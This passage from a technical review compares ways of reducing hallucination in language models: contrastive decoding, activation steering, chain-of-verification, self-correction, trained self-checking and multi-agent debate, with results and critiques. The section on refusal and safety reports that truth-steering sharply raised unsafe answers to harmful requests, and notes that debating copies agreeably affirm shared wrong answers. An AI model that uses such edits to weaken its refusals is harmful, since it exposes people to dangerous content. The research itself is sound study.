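γ = −Σ p_base(w) × log p_base(w)

Here γ is the entropy of the ordinary prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, γ is 0.94, but for two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.20, so the contrast is much weaker.

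DeCoRe made Llama 3 8B follow supplied text more closely. An automatic score for the factual consistency of its news summaries rose from 47.6 to 66.1. However, like context-aware decoding, DeCoRe also increased how often the model repeated planted answers, from 60.6% to 66.1% of cases.

### Null results on instruction-tuned models

Gema and colleagues also compared these methods on questions without a passage. TriviaQA and PopQA test recall of facts. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative. They ran DoLa twice, once with the lower half of the layers as candidates and once with the upper half.

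| Model and decoding | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, greedy | 44.6% | 56.6% | 26.6% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 43.7% | 56.6% | 26.6% |
| DoLa, upper layers | 43.5% | 56.5% | 26.5% |
| DeCoRe | 53.0% | 56.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, greedy | 66.5% | 74.8% | 40.6% |
| Contrast with Llama 3 8B | 76.4% | 72.8% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 66.3% | 74.7% | 40.7% |
| DoLa, upper layers | 47.4% | 74.0% | 40.0% |
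| DeCoRe | 49.1% | 74.8% | 40.6% |

When Gema and colleagues compared DoLa with their own method, DeCoRe, DoLa's large gains on TruthfulQA disappeared. They applied DoLa to the upper layers, the setting that had worked best for the original LLaMA models, and the 70B model's share of informative answers fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. DoLa had previously made LLaMA-33B's answers more informative. DeCoRe did almost as badly as DoLa on the 70B model.

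None of the methods substantially improved recall of facts. Contrasting large and small models raised the TruthfulQA score by ten points but lowered accuracy on PopQA by almost four, so a method can do better on common misconceptions while doing worse on obscure facts. Gema and colleagues describe DeCoRe's effect on factual recall as marginal.

In *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who helped develop SLED, report better results with it on newer models, including Gemma 3, Mistral and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. On two difficult datasets, SLED improved accuracy over both ordinary decoding and DoLa, by 16% in the best case.

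SLED may also need tuning for each model. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) describes adapting SLED to recent models with help from the team that created it, and searching for suitable settings for each model. In one of the paper's examples, a model using SLED correctly wrote that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but concluded that the comedian Josh Blue could not compete because it failed to take his disability into account.

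### Cost

Factual-nucleus sampling adds almost no computation. DoLa reuses layers that the model already computes, and it increased decoding time by 1% to 8% in Chuang and colleagues' tests. Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes about 4% longer than DoLa.

The other contrastive methods need a second prediction for every token. Context-aware decoding and DeCoRe run the same model twice, which can roughly double the computation, while the original contrastive method keeps a second, smaller model in memory. Gema and colleagues tried a less compute-intensive version of DeCoRe for Llama 3 70B, with a smaller model as the reference. It raised the TruthfulQA score to 78.2%, but the share of prompts on which the model followed every checkable instruction, such as a minimum word count, fell from 77.5% to 61.4%.

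## Steering internal activations toward true answers

Activation steering changes the internal vectors from which a model computes its token scores, whereas decoding methods adjust the scores afterward. Steering is meant for cases where the model represents the right answer internally but writes a wrong one.

An activation is a vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes while it processes a token. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. Some of those results come from attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. Each head produces a short vector, which the layer converts to the size of the residual stream before adding it. After the last layer, the stream determines the probabilities for the next token. Adding an extra vector to a head's output alters the stream that every later layer works from, which changes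 the probabilities without changing the weights.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a method (ITI) that later papers often use as a baseline. It has six steps.

1. Collect true and false answers. TruthfulQA's 817 questions come with several of each, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs of a question and an answer.
2. Train a probe on every head. The model reads each pair, and the software records each head's output at the last token. A linear classifier then learns to predict from that output whether the answer is true.
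3. Pick the best heads. Many probes did no better than chance on pairs held back from training, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. Li and colleagues chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. Find a direction for each chosen head by subtracting its average output for false answers from its average output for true ones.
5. Shift the chosen heads along their directions at every token the model generates.
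6. Choose the strength by trying several values on a separate set of questions.

With the edit, a layer's attention heads change the stream as follows:

new stream = old stream + Σ Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h)

The sum covers all heads in the layer. For head *h*, *a_h* is the ordinary output, θ_h is the direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and *Q_h* converts the result to the size of the stream. θ_h is zero for heads that were not chosen. The strength α is the same everywhere. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 20, the edit moves the output by 2, which is far more than the head's ordinary variation. The added vector never changes, so a developer can store it permanently in the model, where it adds almost no computation.

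Li and colleagues tested several directions on LLaMA-7B. They found the directions using one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves.

| Direction | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| Probe's own weights | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 2.21 |
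| Difference of means (ITI) | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 2.41 |

The first score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Cross-entropy is the usual pretraining loss, measured here on ordinary web text, and higher values mean worse predictions. ITI made the model noticeably worse at predicting this text. Assuming natural logarithms, the rise from 2.16 to 2.41 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell from about 11.5% to 9%.

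Li and colleagues compared ITI with a simpler method, putting example questions and answers in the prompt, and the simpler method scored higher. With each method restricted to 5% of the questions, prompting scored 49.5% for true and informative answers and ITI scored 43.5%. Combining the two scored 51.4%.

Stronger steering also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. ITI raised the share of true answers from Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, from 55.6% to 88.6%. But cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, and the paper's scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

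### Projections, rotations and edits that depend on the state

ITI adds the same vector to a head's output whatever the model is writing. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) points out that activations within a layer normally have similar lengths, and that adding a large vector can change those lengths drastically. Other methods edit activations differently. The invented example below uses an activation of two numbers, (3, 4). The first tends to be higher for true answers and the second for false ones.

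| Edit | New activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Add the fixed vector (2, 0) | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Project out the second direction | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| Rotate by about 16 degrees | (4, 3) | 5.0 |

A projection keeps only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, which is a set of directions:

new h = B Bᵀ h

Here *h* is the activation, and the columns of *B* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Spectral editing of activations, a 2024 method that Huang reviews, constructs its projections by measuring how the model's neutral activations vary together with its activations for good and bad examples. It favours the directions linked to the good examples and suppresses those linked to the bad ones. The size of this edit depends on the current activation, since an activation with no component in the suppressed directions stays unchanged. Huang distinguishes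 this from methods that project the steering vector. Those methods can remove irrelevant information, such as topic or style, from the vector, but they still move every activation by the same amount.

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* keeps the length of activations constant by reflecting undesirable ones across a boundary into the desirable region. This avoids one kind of damage, but Huang notes that a rotation can still change the model's choice of an unrelated token. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) instead limits changes to an attention head's query vector in directions that would redirect attention. The head compares this vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to determine which tokens to use.

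Other methods vary whether or how strongly they steer from case to case. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) combines steering vectors with a classifier trained on TruthfulQA, and can backtrack over text the model has already written. Huang also describes a method that learns a different correction for each question. These methods can leave good answers unchanged, but they depend on the classifier or correction model detecting errors.

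The position of an edit also matters. Changing the activations at only the last token of the prompt directly affects the first word of the answer, while changing the keys and values stored for the prompt can affect every later word, because the model attends to them as it generates each one.

### From reading truth to causing it

Li and colleagues report that a probe was 40 percentage points more accurate at judging LLaMA-7B's answers than the model was at answering. They take this as a sign that the model contains more correct information than its answers show. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a probe would be right about half the time by guessing, while randomly generated text would almost never be a correct answer.

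A probe may also be detecting something other than truth. TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions, so a true answer often rejects the question's premise. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", but the correct answer is that none is objectively best. A probe could score well by detecting a sceptical tone, and steering along its direction would make the model more sceptical without improving its recall of facts. One way to check is to test the probe on pairs of statements with the same form but opposite truth values, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain".

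Even if the probe detects truth, the model may not use that information when generating a word. In ITI, for example, the probe's weights are the direction that best separates true from false answers, but steering along them gained only 4 points, compared with 12 for steering along the difference of means.

Steering in random directions tests whether any disturbance of similar size would help. Li and colleagues gained less than one point by steering in a random direction, which is good evidence that the direction matters. But the random edit disturbed the model much less than ITI did, raising cross-entropy by only 0.03 compared with 0.25. A stricter control would use a random edit that disturbs the model as much as ITI does.

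The causal evidence is stronger for the narrower task of labelling statements as true or false. When *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) added truth vectors during this task, the labels switched in almost all cases for three of the four model families, though less reliably for Qwen. The vectors clearly influence these judgments, but to write a correct birthday, a model also has to produce the date, which no general truth vector contains.

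Paraphrased prompts can test whether a steering vector depends on particular wording. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which steering often transferred poorly to slightly reworded prompts. Even on familiar prompts, steering had a strong effect on some examples but no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on others. These experiments covered steering in general, so truth vectors might do better or worse.

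Average accuracy can hide the harm an edit does, so Huang proposes reporting separately how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. One edit corrects 10 errors and makes no right answers wrong, while another corrects 25 errors but makes 15 right answers wrong. Both raise the score to 70, but the second would be a poor choice for a user who already relies on the model's correct answers.

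### Other topics and newer models

Li and colleagues also tested ITI on other question sets, using the same directions and strength. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This is the best evidence that ITI does more than fit TruthfulQA. But the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong options, and the first two sets had just one wrong option per question, written by GPT-4, so the gains don't show that the model would recall more answers without options. *Steering When Necessary* reports that its method beat ITI and the unsteered model on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but these tests were also multiple-choice and used an older model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

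More recent experiments often use the same benchmark to find and test their vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a tenth of TruthfulQA, half to find vectors and half to test them. The test half has only about 40 questions, all concerning misconceptions, and each changes the score by about 2.5 percentage points. Scores from different years may not be comparable, because TruthfulQA's creators have removed outdated questions and now recommend a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer over the original multiple-choice format. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which truthfulness probes generalized poorly, which is a reason to expect vectors built from such probes to transfer poorly to other topics.

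The most thorough test on newer models measures faithfulness to a supplied passage. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compares five steering methods on four models with up to eight billion weights, using NQ-Swap, the test with planted answers. The table shows results before and after steering with the difference-of-means method.

| Model | Follows a conflicting passage | Correct without a passage | Correct with an irrelevant passage |
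|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

The steered models followed the passage more often, and they recalled facts about as well as before when they had no passage. But they did much worse when the passage was irrelevant, such as one naming the 1996 winner of the American college basketball championship when the question asked about 1994. All five methods had this problem, even though the training examples included questions without passages to protect the model's own knowledge. As with context-aware decoding, the edit made the models rely more on whatever text they received.

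### Refusal, safety and general ability

Steering toward truth can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct give false answers to TruthfulQA questions, then applied it in reverse. The last two columns show how often the model gave an unsafe answer to harmful requests from two benchmarks.

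| Strength toward truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy barely changed at steering strengths that left refusals mostly intact. It first rose substantially at strength 3, where the model also gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. ITI and TruthX, which steers along a learned "truthful" direction, also raised truthfulness and the rate of unsafe answers.

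Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that contribute both to false answers and to refusals. When they altered the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model complied with harmful requests much more often. This confirms that those heads support refusal, but it doesn't show that they also affect truthfulness, because disabling them would weaken refusals either way. A comparison with random directions would be useful here too, to show whether any equally strong push has the same effect. The team's remedy, which applies to fine-tuning, identifies the directions used for refusal and blocks training updates along them.

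Tests of general ability can miss this kind of damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for various behaviours made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, while accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA typically changed by less than 5%, with exceptions that included one change of 12.3 points. Goyal and Daumé found that most of their faithfulness edits had little effect on accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems. But one method, which trains the vector directly to make the desired answers more probable, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 28%.

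## Models checking their own claims and one another's

A model can also check a draft after writing it. This requires only further prompts, so it works even with commercial models whose weights and activations are private. Each check requires extra computation and helps only if the model can recognize an error it has just made.

### Chain-of-verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a procedure called CoVe, in which one model performs four steps:

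1. Draft an answer.
2. Write checking questions about the claims in the draft. If the draft dates the Mexican–American War to 1846–1848, a checking question could ask when the war started and ended.
3. Answer the checking questions, preferably without seeing the draft.
4. Compare these answers with the draft and revise it.

In the paper's main example, ChatGPT had to name politicians born in New York City. These are the first three names in its draft.

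| Name in draft | Checking question | Model's answer | In final list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Where was she born? | Chicago | no |
| Donald Trump | Where was he born? | Queens, New York City | yes |
| Michael Bloomberg | Where was he born? | Boston | no |

The model could state all three birthplaces correctly. The original question was harder because it required going from a city to the people born there. The model probably picked Clinton and Bloomberg because both held office in New York. Dhuliawala and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 65B, the model in their main experiments. About 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

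ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim, whether or not it was true, when the checking question was a yes/no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" On a harder set of list-writing tasks, such as listing Mexican animated horror films, precision was 22% with open checking questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A model tends to repeat an error in its draft if it can see the draft while checking it. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared several ways of carrying out the third step, answering the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so an error in one answer cannot affect the next. Factor+revise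 adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares its answer with the draft.

The table shows results for Llama 65B on 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city, and on biographies. The counts are averages per answer.

| Version | Right names | Wrong names | Precision (names) | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% | 16.6 | 55.9% |
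| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% | 12.8 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% | – | – |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% | 11.7 | 63.7% |
| Factor+revise | – | – | – | 12.3 | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison. The two-step and factored versions differed by only about six wrong names across all 56 lists, which is too few to matter, and the factored version did slightly better on the harder lists.

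The lists lost a larger share of their correct content than the biographies did. Across the lists, the two-step version removed about 127 of 165 wrong names, but also 12 of 33 right ones. Multiplying the averages for biographies suggests that factor+revise cut unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported claims only from 9.3 to 8.8. CoVe can also add correct content. On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and recall from 38% to 46%.

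This is good evidence that CoVe improves on a single draft, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation. A biography with ten checking questions needs 23 prompts under factor+revise: one for the draft, one for the questions, ten for the answers, ten for the comparisons and one for the revision. The experiments did not compare this with sampling 23 biographies and keeping the claims that recur. They did test an alternative that needs less computation, which was to tell another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to think step by step. Its FActScore was 41.1%, compared with 41.3% without that instruction.

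CoVe is also limited by the model's own knowledge. A model that has wrongly learned that Bloomberg was born in New York will probably repeat the error when it answers the checking question. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that CoVe may confirm such errors, especially in specialized fields such as engineering. In the biography test, PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, still did better than CoVe on very rare facts.

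### The dispute over self-correction

CoVe breaks a draft into separate questions. A simpler approach asks the model to review and improve the whole draft. In Self-Refine, another 2023 method, the same model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, several times if necessary. The Self-Refine paper reported gains in mathematics, programming, dialogue and other writing tasks.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the right one in the first place. They tested models on math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA). In each round of correction, the model reviewed its previous answer and answered again.

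Huang and colleagues first ran the procedure as some earlier papers had, comparing each new answer with the correct one and stopping as soon as they matched. They then ran it without the correct answers, leaving the model to decide whether to change its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, no outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
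| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain became a loss. Stopping at the right answer cannot lower accuracy, because the model never changes a correct answer and gets more attempts at the questions it missed. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so even replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random picks from the untried options would fix about half of them in two rounds. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

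Without outside help, the model has to fix more answers than it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × share of wrong answers fixed − a × share of right answers spoiled

As models improve, it becomes harder for self-correction to fix more answers than it spoils. GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K before self-correction, so spoiling 1% of its right answers would cancel out the benefit of fixing 21% of its wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking a model to find problems may also lead it to change a correct answer.

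The tests on GPT-4 used only 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA, so some of the smaller drops in accuracy could be due to chance. But accuracy also fell for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none of three review prompts reversed the decline.

Another problem was that some first prompts were poor. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that the model had to use them all. The feedback prompt then had the model identify any that were missing. Self-Refine reported that correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% before any correction, and applying Self-Refine afterwards lowered this to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came largely from telling the model to use every concept.

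### When correction works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research on self-correction up to May 2024. They argue that papers had confused three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only what it already knows; whether it can do so with outside information, such as the result of running a program; and whether correction gives better final answers than other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

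A 2024 survey by Kamoi et al., "When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?", found no major study in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Many of the studies with positive results used the correct answers to guide the correction or started with weak prompts. In some of Self-Refine's tests, the first prompt contained example answers that were wrong for the task, while the correction prompt had proper instructions. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback or after fine-tuning, though many of the fine-tuning methods needed more than 100,000 training examples.

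According to Kamoi and colleagues, the bottleneck in correction is finding the errors, since models can usually fix them once they have reliable feedback. Correction is therefore easiest on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, finding a way to combine four given numbers to make 24 can take many attempts, but checking a proposed solution takes a single calculation.

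They count CoVe's lists as one of the few exceptions to the negative findings, because a model can check each name separately. This suggests why factual claims may be easier to correct than reasoning steps. Clinton's birthplace does not depend on Bloomberg's, so a model can answer each checking question without seeing the rest of the draft. A step in a proof usually depends on earlier steps, so a checker needs to see those steps and may accept a mistake in them. A factual claim can also be checked with a different question from the one that produced it, such as asking where a person was born instead of who was born in a place.

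Self-checking is most promising for long answers with many separate claims, especially where the model has learned the facts but recalled them incorrectly while writing. If someone asks for an obscure chemist's birthday, the answer contains only one claim, and the natural checking question just repeats the original. Reviewing the whole answer did not help on the HotpotQA test, which required facts from memory.

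### Training a model to check itself

These negative results come from models that were only prompted, and training might teach the missing skill. SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, uses reinforcement learning on two successive attempts at the same problem. It adds a bonus when the second attempt is better than the first and a penalty when it is worse, so the model cannot get the full reward by repeating its first answer. The tests covered mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, so they are not direct evidence about factual errors.

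*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to factual questions. Its method, VeriFY, trains a model to check itself in the text it writes before its final answer. The training examples come mostly from the model's own output. One of them reads as follows.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared? |
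| First answer | Dwight D. Eisenhower |
| Checking question | Which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared? |
| Answer to checking question | Harry S. Truman |
| Second answer to the original question | Harry S. Truman |
| Verdict | The two answers are inconsistent |
| Final response | I do not have sufficient knowledge to answer |

The second answer is right, but the model still learns to abstain because VeriFY uses disagreement between the answers as a sign of doubt, without determining which is correct.

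A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes the checking questions and verdicts for the training examples. The questions can take several forms. If a model answers that Toronto is the capital of Canada, for example, the checking question might rephrase the original question or ask which country has Toronto as its capital. Rephrasing alone balanced precision and recall better than any other single form, but Altinisik and colleagues used a mixture of the four best forms in their main tests.

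### Keeping wrong answers out of the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on the Peanuts example would also train the model to write "Dwight D. Eisenhower". VeriFY prevents this by masking, which means leaving the wrong answers out of the loss. The version called minimal masking uses

L = −Σ log p(token | question, all earlier text)

where the sum covers only the tokens in stages without a factual error. The wrong answer stays in the text that the model reads, so the model can learn to write the verdict that follows it. But no part of the loss rewards the model for producing that answer.

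A stricter version, span masking, masks everything up to and including the last wrong stage. In the Peanuts example, both versions mask the same text because only the first answer is wrong. If the second answer had also been wrong, minimal masking would have masked only the two answers. Span masking would also have masked the checking question and its answer, leaving the model to learn only the verdict and the final response.

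Altinisik and colleagues compared VeriFY with two other abstention methods. Knowledge probing fine-tunes the model on its own answers after replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". The other method samples several answers and abstains if fewer than half agree with the model's main answer. The table shows results per 100 TriviaQA questions, leaving out those on which the model abstained.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: right | Gemma-2-9B: wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong |
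|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 22.0 | 79.9 | 14.8 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 70.2 | 9.5 |
| Agreement among samples | 74.0 | 11.3 | 58.4 | 2.1 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 73.8 | 10.4 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 75.0 | 10.1 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7 | 10.0 | 75.8 | 9.7 |

The benefit depends heavily on the model. With span masking, Gemma-2-9B gave 12 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about 2 fewer right ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 5 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones, so right answers made up nearly half of the reduction. The paper's abstract reports that VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% while recall fell by 0.4% to 5.7%. These ranges are hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results. On TriviaQA, for example, span masking cut Gemma-3-4B's wrong answers by 76%, from 42.8 to 10.4 per 100, while its right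 answers fell from 57.1 to 51.7.

Masking also did not always work as intended. If training on wrong answers makes a model repeat them, the unmasked version should give more wrong answers than the masked versions. This happened for three of the eight models tested. For the other five, including Gemma-2-9B, the unmasked version gave fewer wrong answers than either masked version, but also fewer right ones. Masking mainly made those five models answer more often.

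Sampling several answers worked about as well as VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B. It did badly on Llama-3.1-8B and worse on the smaller Llama and Qwen models, but Altinisik and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' inability to judge whether two answers agree. A better judge might have narrowed the gap. VeriFY's clearer advantage is that it needs only one response, though a longer one, when the model is in use.

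Training used only TriviaQA, and the effect carried over to other questions with a larger loss of right answers. On HotpotQA, minimal masking cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 46.7 to 23.7 per 100, but its right answers also fell, from 37.0 to 30.2.

Altinisik and colleagues' choice of training examples leaves a gap. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded the cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. This makes the training signal clear, but it also means that answers that agree are always right during training, which is not true in use. The model is therefore not trained to catch its most consistent errors.

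The examples also have to suit the model. When the team trained Gemma-2-9B on examples from Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 77.8% to 79.9%. Examples from another model family reflect that family's uncertainty, which does not necessarily match the gaps in Gemma's knowledge.

### Cross-examination

One model can answer a question while another model, or a second copy of the same one, checks the answer. In LM vs LM, a 2023 method by Roi Cohen, May Hamri and colleagues, one model makes a claim and another acts as an examiner, asking follow-up questions until it can decide whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model claims that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1908. The examiner might ask when she won her first and how many years passed between them. The answers "1903" and "eight years" imply 1911,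 which contradicts the claim.

Unlike CoVe, cross-examination lets each question depend on the previous answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues report that in the LM vs LM experiments, the inconsistencies it exposed were a better sign of factual errors than the model's confidence scores. Cross-examination only detects errors, so the software still has to correct the claim, delete it or abstain. Like CoVe, it also misses a false claim when the model's related answers are consistent with it.

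### Multi-agent debate

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question and then revise their answers after reading the others'. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a problem in which two copies of ChatGPT had to find the total number of gems in a chest containing 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

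| Round | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 595 |
| 2 | 560 | 595 |
| 3 | 595 | 595 |

In the first round, the copies worked separately, and copy 1 guessed that there were 40 rubies. In the second, each copy received the other's solution and wrote an updated answer. Copy 1 adopted the correct number of rubies, 140, but miscounted the emeralds. In the third round, it accepted copy 2's answer, which was correct. In some other problems, every copy started with a wrong answer, but they still reached the right one by debating.

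To test factual accuracy, Du and colleagues had a model write biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, usually with three copies debating for two rounds. A single copy scored 66.0%, a single copy that reviewed its own biography scored 68.3%, and debating copies scored 73.8%. The copies' answers tended to differ on facts about which the model was uncertain, and the final biographies often omitted these facts.

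The scoring method may exaggerate the improvement. ChatGPT judged whether each biography was consistent with a list of facts from Wikipedia, and the score ignored any fact for which ChatGPT's judgment was uncertain. A biography may therefore score no lower for leaving out a doubtful fact, even if the fact was true. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the score misses invented claims on subjects that the list doesn't cover. The result suggests that debate removes contradictions of known facts, but cannot show how much correct detail or how many invented claims remained.

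Debate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 63.9% to 71.1%, while self-review lowered it to 57.7%. The comparison used only 100 questions, and the margins of error were about five points.

### Debate compared with voting

A debate among three copies of a model over two rounds requires at least six responses, so a fair comparison would give a simpler method the same number. That method is usually self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. Du and colleagues left voting out of their factual tests, saying the responses were hard to compare. That reason applies to biographies but not to multiple-choice questions, where votes are easy to count.

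Huang and colleagues ran the comparison on all 1,319 GSM8K problems, using the same version of ChatGPT and debate prompts. They counted rounds from the first exchange of answers, so three copies had produced nine responses after two rounds, including their three initial answers.

| Responses per problem | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

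Debate and voting both did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time. But voting beat debate when both used the same number of responses, and a second round of debate added nothing. Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting, 85% to 81%, but they tested only 100 problems and gave voting fewer responses than debate. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works mainly by finding the answer the model's copies agree on, much as voting does, and that the criticism contributes little.

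This result concerns mathematics, where an answer is a single number. Voting cannot choose between whole biographies, so debate might still be useful for combining them. A better baseline for that task would split several biographies into atomic claims and keep the claims that most of the biographies support. Kamoi and colleagues found in 2024 that many papers on self-correction did not compare it with strong alternatives that use similar amounts of compute, so it was still unclear whether self-correction was better.

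### Why copies share errors

Voting and debate work best when the copies make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights, so their answers differ only because of random sampling or different prompts. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a common mistake more likely to win. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among nine samples is then right 73% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote is right 27% of the time.

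Debate can make this worse because the copies see one another's answers after the first round. Du and colleagues describe the models as fairly "agreeable". They almost always settled on one answer, and when it was wrong they confidently affirmed it. Prompts that encouraged the copies to stick to their own solutions produced longer debates and better results. But when all the copies gave the same answer to a factual question, it was very hard to get any of them to change it. This is useful if the shared answer is right, but it also makes errors learned in training harder to correct.

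Huang's 2026 review makes the same point about repeated sampling. Disagreement among the sampled answers can reveal uncertainty, but agreement is not independent confirmation, since several answers may repeat one memorized error.

### Mixing different models

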